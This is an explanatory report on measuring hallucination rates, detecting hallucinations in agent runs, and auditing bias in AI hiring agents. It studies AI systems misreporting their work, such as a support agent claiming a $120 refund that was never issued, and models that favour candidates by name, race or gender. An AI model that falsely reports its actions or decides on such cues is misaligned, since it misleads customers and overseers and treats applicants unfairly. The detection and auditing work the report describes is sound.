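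The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra made up an answer to 59% of the questions that it did not answer correctly. On the other 41% of those questions, it declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer. The 59% is therefore not the share of all its answers that were made up.

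To find the share of *all* questions that a model gets wrong, let *a* be its accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate. The share of wrong answers is then

*w* = *h*(1 − *a*).

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is accuracy minus wrong answers (*a* − *w*) in percentage points. Any two of the published figures determine the rest, up to rounding.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
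|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess at. The Decoder, a news site, describes a high rate on this test as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

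A low rate can also come from saying very little. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so it would score 0% here. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 8%.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in a specialist newsletter, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which by that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong.

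None of these figures is the rate a shop would see in its own traffic. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, whereas the shop's agent can look up the order and the policy. Its questions are also deliberately hard. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

The formula still shows why a shop's own rate could be so different. Suppose an agent answers 97% of customers' questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 59% of the rest. About 1.8% of all its answers are then wrong. Another shop uses a model that gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but its document search is so poor that this happens with 30% of questions. Its customers get wrong answers 1.2% of the time, which is only about a third less often, even though its model's rate is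 almost fifteen times lower. Both calculations assume that a model guesses at the same rate at work as in the test, which may not be true. They also leave out false statements that don't answer a question, such as a false report of a refund. To get its own rate, a shop needs people to check a random sample of its conversations.

A shop that took 59% as its base rate would also overestimate the share of its alerts that are correct. With the evaluator from the refund example, 92% of alerts would be correct at a base rate of 59%, but only 13% at 1.8%.

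## Methods for detecting hallucinations and how well they work

The hypothetical evaluator agent in the refund example caught 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. Published tests on agent runs mostly show worse rates. Every detection method compares an output with something else, such as the evidence in the trace, further answers from the same model, a fixed rule or labelled examples of past mistakes. The choice of comparison largely determines which errors a method can catch.

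### Checking each claim against the evidence

A reply can be mostly right and still contain one harmful falsehood, so many detectors first split it into separate claims. A language model usually does the splitting. For each claim, a program then picks out the most relevant passage of evidence, and a checker decides whether the passage supports the claim. This gives a score:

support score = supported claims / all claims.

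Suppose the shop's agent writes: "Your headphones cost $120 and were delivered on Monday. We give a full refund for goods that arrive broken. We have refunded $120 to your card."

| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The headphones cost $120 | Order record | Yes |
| They were delivered on Monday | Order record | Yes |
| Goods that arrive broken qualify for a full refund | Refund policy | Yes |
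| The shop has refunded $120 to her card | None | No |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the agent added six more true statements, the score would rise to 0.9, but the customer would still not have a refund.

The checker can be a judge or a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a smaller model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detection methods, used an NLI model and averaged its probabilities over all the claims. If the probabilities here were 0.96, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.02, the average would be 0.72, which looks tolerable. Flagging a reply on its lowest score, here 0.02, is safer, but false alarms add up. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of each other, it will flag 26% of fully supported ten-claim replies (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

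This method needs one model call to split the reply and one check per claim. It works well when the evidence is in the trace, but it does not check whether that evidence is correct. An agent that reads the old returns page and says 60 days gets a perfect score. The method also does not detect anything the reply leaves out, and careless splitting can introduce errors, such as by dropping the condition that a returned coat must be unworn.

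A checker can instead look for evidence outside the trace. In Cherif's version, a program retrieves five passages for each claim, multiplies the probability that each passage implies the claim by the passage's relevance, and keeps the highest score. This could expose the 60-day error if the search finds the new policy page. It costs more, and a web search can't show whether the shop paid a particular customer.

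### Sampling several answers

A model with no basis for an answer may give a different one each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) based a test on this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In one of their examples, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers *confabulations*.

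Their program asks the question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose a model is asked for a shop's return period ten times and answers 30 days six times, 60 days three times and 14 days once. The entropy of these answers is *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. The firm chooses a threshold and flags answers when *H* exceeds it.

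Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version that did not group answers by meaning. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. The program can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the program treated the answers as different, which raised the entropy.

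Long replies need an extra step because two versions may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler version that generates 25 new responses, sorts them by whether they imply a claim, contradict it or do neither, and uses the entropy of the three groups as the claim's score. As written, this formula gives 0 whether all 25 responses contradict the claim or all 25 support it, so a firm that uses it should also check which group is the largest.

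Sampling does not catch errors that a model makes consistently. If the agent has read the old returns page, it will probably say 60 days ten times out of ten. In *Confident and Wrong*, all five of GPT-5's submissions were wrong on 19 coding tasks. This suggests that consistent errors are common in agents' work too, although the five submissions may not all have been wrong in the same way.

Cherif's results are a more extreme case. In 600 answers from four small models, semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif suggests that the models converged on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrased correct answers in more varied ways. A third of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so this kind of error was likely. The judge and the search for outside evidence also tended to score wrong answers as more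 reliable than correct ones. The best method, having the model rate its own claims from 1 to 10, had an AUROC of only 0.688. Cherif reversed the three misleading scores before comparing the methods, but a firm would need labelled examples to know that they should be reversed. The models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may well behave differently.

Sampling is also expensive. In the headphones trace, the last model call cost about 0.66 cents, so ten repeats would cost about 6.6 cents, almost five times as much as the original run. The shop cannot repeat the whole run, because that might issue ten refunds, so it can only regenerate the final message from the recorded trace. If the agent looked up the wrong order at the start, all ten messages will describe the wrong order.

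*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activations. Firms that access a model through an API usually cannot see these activations, but they could run the answer through a second, open model and measure the probability it assigns to the words. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with the first's.

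### Rule checks on tool calls

Ordinary code can catch some hallucinations without any model. The shop could apply rules such as these to every trace:

- Each tool call must name a real tool and contain all required fields in the right format.
- A reply may report a refund only after a successful payment request.
- The amount in the reply must match the amount in the payment system's confirmation.
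- If a tool returns an empty result, the agent must repeat the call or report the problem.

The second rule catches the missing $120 refund, and the fourth catches the Chiller 6 answer. These checks cost almost nothing and can run before the customer sees the reply. Recognising from free text that a reply reports a refund is harder, but Advani classified agents' last messages by their wording, which suggests that this is often feasible.

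Rules find only the errors that someone has anticipated. Qiu and colleagues point out that agent software already blocks many obvious mistakes, so the hallucinations that pass format checks may be riskier. Their prompt for judges gives an example in which a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin. The search returns a real flight, and the agent presents it as a flight to Paris. Every field in the tool call is valid. A rule that compared the destination in the reply with the one in the tool call would catch the mistake, but someone would have to write that rule, along with separate rules for dates and passenger names.

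Tests on synthetic traces can make rules look better than they are. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planted 48 faults in 30 synthetic traces, and their rules found all of them with no false alarms. On real work, however, a rule for flagging unusually heavy tool use also flagged runs that legitimately needed many tools.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples rather than written rules. People label past outputs as good or bad, and a training program adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier is usually small and needs little computing power, but the errors in its training data may not resemble those it later has to detect.

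Badave and colleagues trained three classifiers on Trajel, their set of 225 runs. One read a single step at a time, one compared each step with the steps before it, and one read the whole run. Their AUROCs were 0.61, 0.69 and 0.60. The paper also reports F1, which combines alert precision *P* with the detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The classifiers scored between 0.53 and 0.59, well below the 0.81 that a program would score by flagging every run. Since 68.3% of the runs were hallucinated, such a program would have a precision of 0.683 and a detection rate of 1. The classifiers' low scores may be due more to the small dataset, which had only 225 examples, than to a weakness of classifiers in general.

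More training data did not solve the problem of unfamiliar errors. Qiu and colleagues trained two models on HaluCheck, adding 5,000 examples at a time. Both models got better on new HaluCheck examples but worse on English texts and agent runs from other datasets. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested a classifier on a kind of question that was not in its training data. A classifier therefore makes most sense for a firm with thousands of reviewed conversations of one kind, and the firm should retest it whenever the agent's work changes.

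### Judges on altered texts and agent runs

A judge receives the output, the criteria and, ideally, the evidence, and returns a verdict. It needs no training examples and can handle errors that nobody wrote a rule for. Qiu and colleagues tested this method in HaluCheck, giving 14 models factual texts and agent runs in English and Chinese to judge. About half of the items in each test set contained a hallucination. A correct verdict scored one point and "uncertain" half a point, so a model could get 50% by guessing or by always answering "uncertain".

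| Judge | Factual text, English | Factual text, Chinese | Agent runs, English | Agent runs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 77.6% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

Giving half a point for "uncertain" makes cautious models look less accurate than they are when they give a verdict. GPT-5 Mini scored 65% on English text but answered "uncertain" 56% of the time. When the models gave a verdict, GPT-5 Mini was right about 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 92%. A firm could use such a model and send the uncertain cases to a person. This would hardly help on agent runs, because no model answered "uncertain" more than 2.2% of the time there.

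GPT-5.4 had the best score on agent runs, 72.4% in English, but it would also produce many false alarms in live use. The score alone does not give the model's separate error rates. If the model caught 80% of bad runs, it would have to flag about 35% of good ones, and if 6% of runs were bad, only 13% of its alerts would be correct. On Chinese agent runs, 12 of the 14 models scored between 45% and 53%, so they flagged good runs about as often as bad ones.

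Qiu and colleagues suggest that agent runs are harder to check because a judge cannot rely on its knowledge of the world. It has to follow the user's request, the tool definitions and the results across many steps. Planning hallucinations were the hardest to detect. On average, the models caught 73% of them, compared with 82% of tool-use and 84% of perception hallucinations.

Most of these errors were artificial, inserted by language models into real texts and runs. To see whether this mattered, Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on natural errors. Accuracy on the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for agent runs, although the correlation for F1 on agent runs was 0.69. A firm should therefore not choose a judge for its agents by HaluCheck accuracy alone. Newer models are available and may do better.

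Judges can use a search engine to check claims. Qiu and colleagues tested this with five Qwen3 models on factual text and found that search results improved detection more than letting the models reason at length. Weaker models gained most, though even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it. Search is useful for checking claims about the public world, but to check claims about an order or a payment, the judge needs access to the firm's own records.

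### What Trajel's judge missed

In Trajel, a judge and a human reviewer independently assessed each run. They agreed on 176 of 224 runs, or 78.6%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both labelled most runs as hallucinated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

The human flagged 68.3% of the runs and the judge 79.0%, so they would agree on 60.6% if they labeled runs independently at those rates. Their actual agreement was 78.6%, which gives a kappa of (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.456. Badave and colleagues call this moderate. The judge's F1 was 0.855, only slightly above the 0.812 that flagging every run would score.

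The judge caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs, a detection rate of 92%, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 51%. In Trajel, where most runs were hallucinated, 80% of its flags were correct. If 6% of runs were hallucinated, only about 10% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Its success also depended heavily on the type of hallucination:

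| Type | Runs labelled by humans | Found by the judge | Wrongly labelled by the judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 95 | 78 | 26 | 0.784 |
| Factual | 65 | 50 | 24 | 0.719 |
| Scope | 48 | 32 | 9 | 0.719 |
| Logical | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0.258 |
| Referential | 17 | 3 | 7 | 0.222 |

Badave and colleagues argue that referential and logical errors are hard to detect because the judge has to compare several steps. The prompt may also be part of the reason, because it counted a mention as a referential error only if the thing mentioned did not exist at all. An agent's reference to a real photo that the customer never sent would fit only the human definition. The prompt also had no separate field for tool results, which a judge needs to detect that a "result" never arrived.

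In another respect, the test was too easy, because the judge's prompt included the expected answer, which a live system would not have. Only one person reviewed each run, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the reviewer's. Trajel is better evidence that a single overall score can hide large differences between error types than it is of how a well-designed judge would perform in practice.

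### Signals from the run itself

Some signs of hallucination might be detectable without a judge. Badave and colleagues compared five yes-or-no signals with the human labels and found that "clarity and justification" was the best predictor. Reviewers found hallucinations in 94% of the runs without this signal and 9% of the runs with it, for an estimated AUROC of 0.908. Badave and colleagues recommend such signals for lightweight monitoring while an agent works.

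However, this signal is itself an evaluator's verdict. AssetOpsBench, the benchmark on which Trajel builds, produces all five marks when it evaluates a finished run. To decide whether an agent's reasoning is clear and justified, an evaluator has to read it and check its support, which is most of the work of detecting a hallucination. "Task completion", another strong predictor, has the same problem, because a shop that could already tell which refunds its agent had completed would not need a signal to find the missing ones.

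For a yes-or-no mark, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs that pass. Calculated this way, Trajel's judge scores only 0.71. Asking a judge whether the reasoning is clear and justified may therefore work better than asking it directly about hallucinations, though nobody has shown that this would work on live runs.

Empty results, repeated calls and retries are events in the run itself, and a program can count them with very little computation. They are more useful for choosing which traces to examine than for judging whether an agent hallucinated, because an agent that receives an empty result and tells the user so has done nothing wrong.

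### Cheaper judges and their errors

A general-purpose judge can cost nearly as much as the agent it checks, or more. *Decision models*, which became available in 2026, are a cheaper alternative. They choose between fixed labels, such as "hallucination" and "no hallucination", and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, on 9,852 items. The paper used balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good outputs that pass.

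| Error type | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 79% | 82% |
| Invents facts | 83% | 82% |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the supplied source | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 73% | 77% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71% | 79% |

Perplexity Decider was the best decision model on every type of hallucination except invented facts, and it cost less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol. It was as accurate as GPT-6 Sol on this measure when checking a reply against supplied documents.

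But equal balanced accuracy can conceal opposite errors. On conflicts with a supplied source, Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of good answers. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 answers of which 60 are bad, along with those of jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Alert precision |
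|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 83% | 41 | 30 | 58% |
| jev | 83% | 48 | 135 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 56 | 271 | 17% |

A shop with one person to read alerts would probably prefer Perplexity Decider, but a hospital might accept 271 false alarms to catch 15 more errors.

The probabilities were of limited use for deciding which verdicts people should review. GPT-6 Sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A firm whose staff reviewed only the verdicts below 90% would therefore miss most of the errors. The decision models were less overconfident on average, but their confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well.

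Even so, Liu, Xue and colleagues put confidence to use in a *cascade*, where the best decision model gives the verdict unless its confidence is low, and otherwise passes the item to another model. This raised balanced accuracy to about 85% on invented facts and on conflicts with a source, above GPT-6 Sol in both cases and at no more than 3.3% of its cost. They set the confidence cut-offs on the same items they used for testing, but setting them on separate items lowered the scores by at most about half a point. The cascade did not close the gap on self-contradictions or broken instructions, because the other models tended to fail on the same items.

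These were mostly single responses and documents rather than agent runs with tool calls. The results apply most directly to an agent's final reply, and only if the judge also receives the documents the agent used.

### Finding the faulty step

After an alert, someone has to find where the run went wrong. AgentHallu tests whether judges can help by identifying the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to find that step in 443 hallucinated runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

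Gemini 2.5 Pro found the step for 64% of reasoning errors but only 15% of tool-use errors. The best model on tool use, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found it for 19%. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to track how each tool call changes the system's state. GPT-5 also did worse on longer runs, finding the step in 40% of runs with up to five steps but only 24% of runs with more than ten.

Showing the judge one step at a time and stopping at the first hallucination raised GPT-5's success rate from 33% to 43%, but more than tripled its token use, from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run. This method was slightly worse at deciding whether a run contained any hallucination. A firm could therefore have a judge read the whole run to decide whether to raise an alert, and use the step-by-step method only after an alert. AgentHallu is hard by design, so scores would probably be higher on ordinary runs.

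*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, gives even lower figures. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which people marked 841 errors of many kinds. A judge had to name both the type and the location of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on programming tasks. These scores do not measure hallucination detection alone, because the test was strict and 42% of the errors were formatting errors or breaches of instructions. The programming traces also averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not read them in full.

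Current models are much newer than those in either test, but they still have to handle long traces. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses one agent to condense the trace before others diagnose the fault, although according to its conclusion, the quality of the analysis depends on the underlying models. The condensed trace also has to keep the details needed for diagnosis, since no judge could find the fault in the Chiller 6 run if the empty result were dropped.

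People are slow at this work too. The annotators for TRAIL needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and Trajel's reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes for much shorter traces. At 10 minutes each, the 142 alerts in the refund example would take almost 24 hours to review.

### Which method suits which error

| Error | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an action that did not happen | Rule that compares the reply with the tool calls or the payment system | Someone has to write a rule for each action |
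| Contradicts or goes beyond a document or tool result | Claim check against the trace, with an NLI model, decision model or judge | Accepts whatever the source says |
| Guesses a fact from memory | Several samples, or a judge with search | Sampling misses consistent errors |
| Repeats an outdated source | Search of the firm's current documents | The search may find the old page again |
| Contradicts itself or breaks an instruction | Strong general-purpose judge | Cheap judges do clearly worse |
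| Refers to something absent from the run | Check of each reference against the earlier steps | Trajel's judge found only 3 of 17 |
| Does another agent's job | List of the tools each agent may use | Does not cover promises made in text |

The evidence for these pairings is uneven. The decision-model study directly supports using cheap judges to detect conflicts with a source and stronger judges to detect broken instructions. The case for rules rests mainly on reasoning about how they work, since the only test of them described here used planted faults. No study described here compares all the methods on the same live agent runs.

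The shop could sensibly start with rules for refunds and other actions that move money. A cheap judge model could then compare every reply with the order record and the policy, and a stronger one could review a smaller number of whole traces. Sampling would add little, because the agent should be looking up its answers rather than recalling them.

These methods would not detect an error in the source data, such as a stock system that reports four pairs of headphones when the shelf is empty. The stock record supports the agent's statement, repeated samples agree with it, and the tool call is valid, so someone has to count the headphones to find the error.

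## Bias in an agent's decisions and how to measure it

Bias in an agent's decisions is a pattern across many cases. If a screening agent rejects a woman with a Black-sounding name, the rejection alone does not show whether her name or sex played a part. To find out, someone has to compare the rejection with the agent's decisions about other applicants, or with its decision on the same résumé under another name.

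Offensive or stereotyped wording is a different problem, because a reader can find it in a single output, such as a statement that a woman "may struggle in a technical role". Microsoft's *Evaluation* (2025), a guide for developers of multi-agent systems, lists bias detection as a job for a judge and gives the example of flagging responses that reinforce gender stereotypes. This check is useful, but an agent could pass it every time and still reject women more often than equally qualified men.

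### Comparing selection rates

Suppose a screening agent reads 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It advances 300 applicants from Group 1 and 225 from Group 2. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that it advances, then

selection ratio = *p*₂ / *p*₁ = 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75.

Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.75 would be a warning sign.

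The ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. For that, the firm can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the share of all applicants who were advanced, 0.2625. The difference of 0.075 is about 3.8 standard errors. If the agent treated the groups alike, a gap this large would appear about once in 7,000 comparisons.

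Suppose a smaller firm's agent advances 12 of 40 applicants from Group 1 and 9 of 40 from Group 2. The ratio is again 0.75, but the difference is only 0.76 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. At these selection rates, the firm would need about 275 applicants per group for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a gap seriously.

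In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 30% and 29.5% differ by more than two standard errors, although their ratio is 0.98. A firm should therefore look at the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance.

The measured size of a bias also depends on whether the firm uses a ratio or a difference. In a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, the callback rate was about 3.2 percentage points higher for applicants with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Few applicants received any callback, so this difference amounted to 50% more callbacks.

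### Why reading one decision at a time misses the pattern

In the larger example, the agent rejected 775 applicants from Group 2. If the agent had advanced Group 2 at the same rate as Group 1, 75 of those rejected applicants would have gone forward, but the individual decisions don't show which 75. Each rejection might give a reason such as "less experience with the required software", and the résumé might well support it.

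An evaluator agent that scores these rejections one by one could correctly mark every reason as faithful to the résumé. It would still miss the bias if the hiring agent overlooked the same weakness in applicants from Group 1. To detect the bias, the evaluator needs the decisions on both groups, or on two versions of the same application.

### Comparing error rates

Selection rates leave out whether the applicants were qualified. If the firm has a reliable way to decide this, it can calculate two error rates for each group:

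miss rate = qualified applicants rejected / all qualified applicants

false-advance rate = unqualified applicants advanced / all unqualified applicants.

The measure of bias is the difference between the groups' rates, for example the miss rate in Group 2 minus the miss rate in Group 1. Suppose that the 2,000 applicants in the larger example break down as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
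| Qualified | 400 | 250 |
| Unqualified | 600 | 750 |
| Qualified and advanced | 240 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Unqualified and advanced | 60 (10%) | 75 (10%) |
| All advanced | 300 | 225 |

In both groups, the agent misses 40% of qualified applicants and wrongly advances 10% of unqualified ones. It therefore shows no bias when measured by error rates, even though its selection ratio is 0.75.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the firm's judgment of who was qualified. If managers have long underrated people from Group 2 and the firm treats the managers' ratings as the right answers, an agent that repeats the managers' mistakes will appear accurate. The firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, but it could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of their applications with the names and the agent's verdicts hidden. This is slow, and the recruiters may disagree.

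### Swapping a name

The firm can also give the agent the same résumé twice and change only the name, or another cue to the applicant's identity. Let *n* be the number of résumés, *b* the number that the agent advances only under a Group 1 name, and *c* the number that it advances only under a Group 2 name. Then

swap gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

Pairs with the same decision under both names do not affect the gap. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, therefore uses only the pairs with different decisions:

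χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this test on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. The model advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names (χ² ≈ 186). The model made the same decision under both names in 94% of pairs, so a person who checked a few pairs would probably have missed the gap.

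A swap test needs two controls. The first is to run the identical résumé twice, because some pairs will differ by chance alone. The second is to run the résumé with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either name. A test that only swapped male and female names could have missed these effects.

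### Why the measures conflict

In the larger example, the firm could raise the selection ratio to 1 by advancing 300 applicants from Group 2, but its error rates would then differ between the groups. If it still advanced 75 unqualified applicants, it would have to advance 225 of the 250 qualified ones, or 90%, compared with 60% in Group 1. If it still advanced 150 qualified applicants, it would have to advance 150 unqualified ones, or 20% of the unqualified applicants in Group 2, compared with 10% in Group 1.

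A more accurate agent would not solve this. An agent that made no mistakes would advance 400 applicants from Group 1 and 250 from Group 2, and the ratio would drop to 0.63. Equal error rates lead to equal selection rates only if the groups contain the same share of qualified applicants, or if the agent's decisions don't depend on qualifications.

A similar tension exists in lending. A 2022 study by Fuster and colleagues, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that machine learning could predict credit outcomes more accurately while increasing disparities between racial groups. The study did not involve language models, but the conflict is mathematical and applies to any method of selection.

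A swap test can give a different result from both of the other measures. Suppose an agent ignores names but rejects most applicants with an employment gap, and such gaps are more common in Group 2. Its swap gap would be zero, but its selection ratio would be well below 1. Whether this is unfair depends largely on whether an employment gap predicts how well an applicant would do the job.

An agent can also be biased when the selection ratio shows no disparity. Suppose Group 2's applicants are stronger one year, but the agent penalises Group 2 names, lowering the group's selection rate by three percentage points, so that 300 of 1,000 advance instead of 330. If 300 of 1,000 also advance from Group 1, the selection ratio is exactly 1, and only the swap test would reveal the penalty.

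The firm should decide which measures to use, and how large a gap would prompt action, before it sees the results. Otherwise it can choose a measure on which the agent looks fair. For a screening agent, it makes sense to use at least the selection ratio and a swap test, because neither requires knowing who was qualified.

### Name swaps across 14 models

In their full experiment, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs. For each posting, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, employment history, age and gender but different names. Each model played an HR manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers.

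Here are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

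Both of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps could easily be due to chance. Among the 14 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first made models overcorrect for bias and then brought them closer to equal treatment. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak. The test is also simpler than an agent's work, since each model received one short profile and gave a one-word answer without using tools.

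The direction of bias changed from one model to another, which may be the more useful finding for a firm. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap went from +2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and about zero for GPT-5.4-mini. A bias test of an agent may therefore no longer be valid after the firm switches to a new model. A firm that watches only for discrimination against minorities could also miss a gap in the other direction.

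### Salaries, job lists and recommendations

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés by crossing two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the candidate's experience and qualifications the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive phrases. In one example, the candidate was either Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", or Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

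Five models assessed every version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. In each role, they estimated a salary, ranked ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899. The gap also appeared within every racial group, while differences between racial groups were less consistent.

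Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the name from that of the phrases by using the same phrases in the male and female versions of 300 résumés. Three of four models still estimated a higher salary for the version with a male name, title and pronouns when acting as recruiters, but only one did when acting as a senior HR expert. The male-coded phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

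Removing names from applications would therefore probably leave part of the gap. The remaining gap may not be entirely unfair, because a "technical lead" and a "people manager" may do different jobs. The phrases also came from a language model, and nobody asked human readers whether they sounded male or female.

Among the other outputs, the suggested jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men, so an auditor who looked only at the job lists would have found little bias. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, but this mostly reflected the phrases that Keita and colleagues had put into the résumés.

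The higher salaries for men are compatible with the finding that most newer models favour women for interviews, because an agent could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them. The two experiments used different cues and mostly different models, so they can't show whether any one model does both. A firm should test each decision its agent makes, including any salary it proposes.

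### When the prompt or the judge changes

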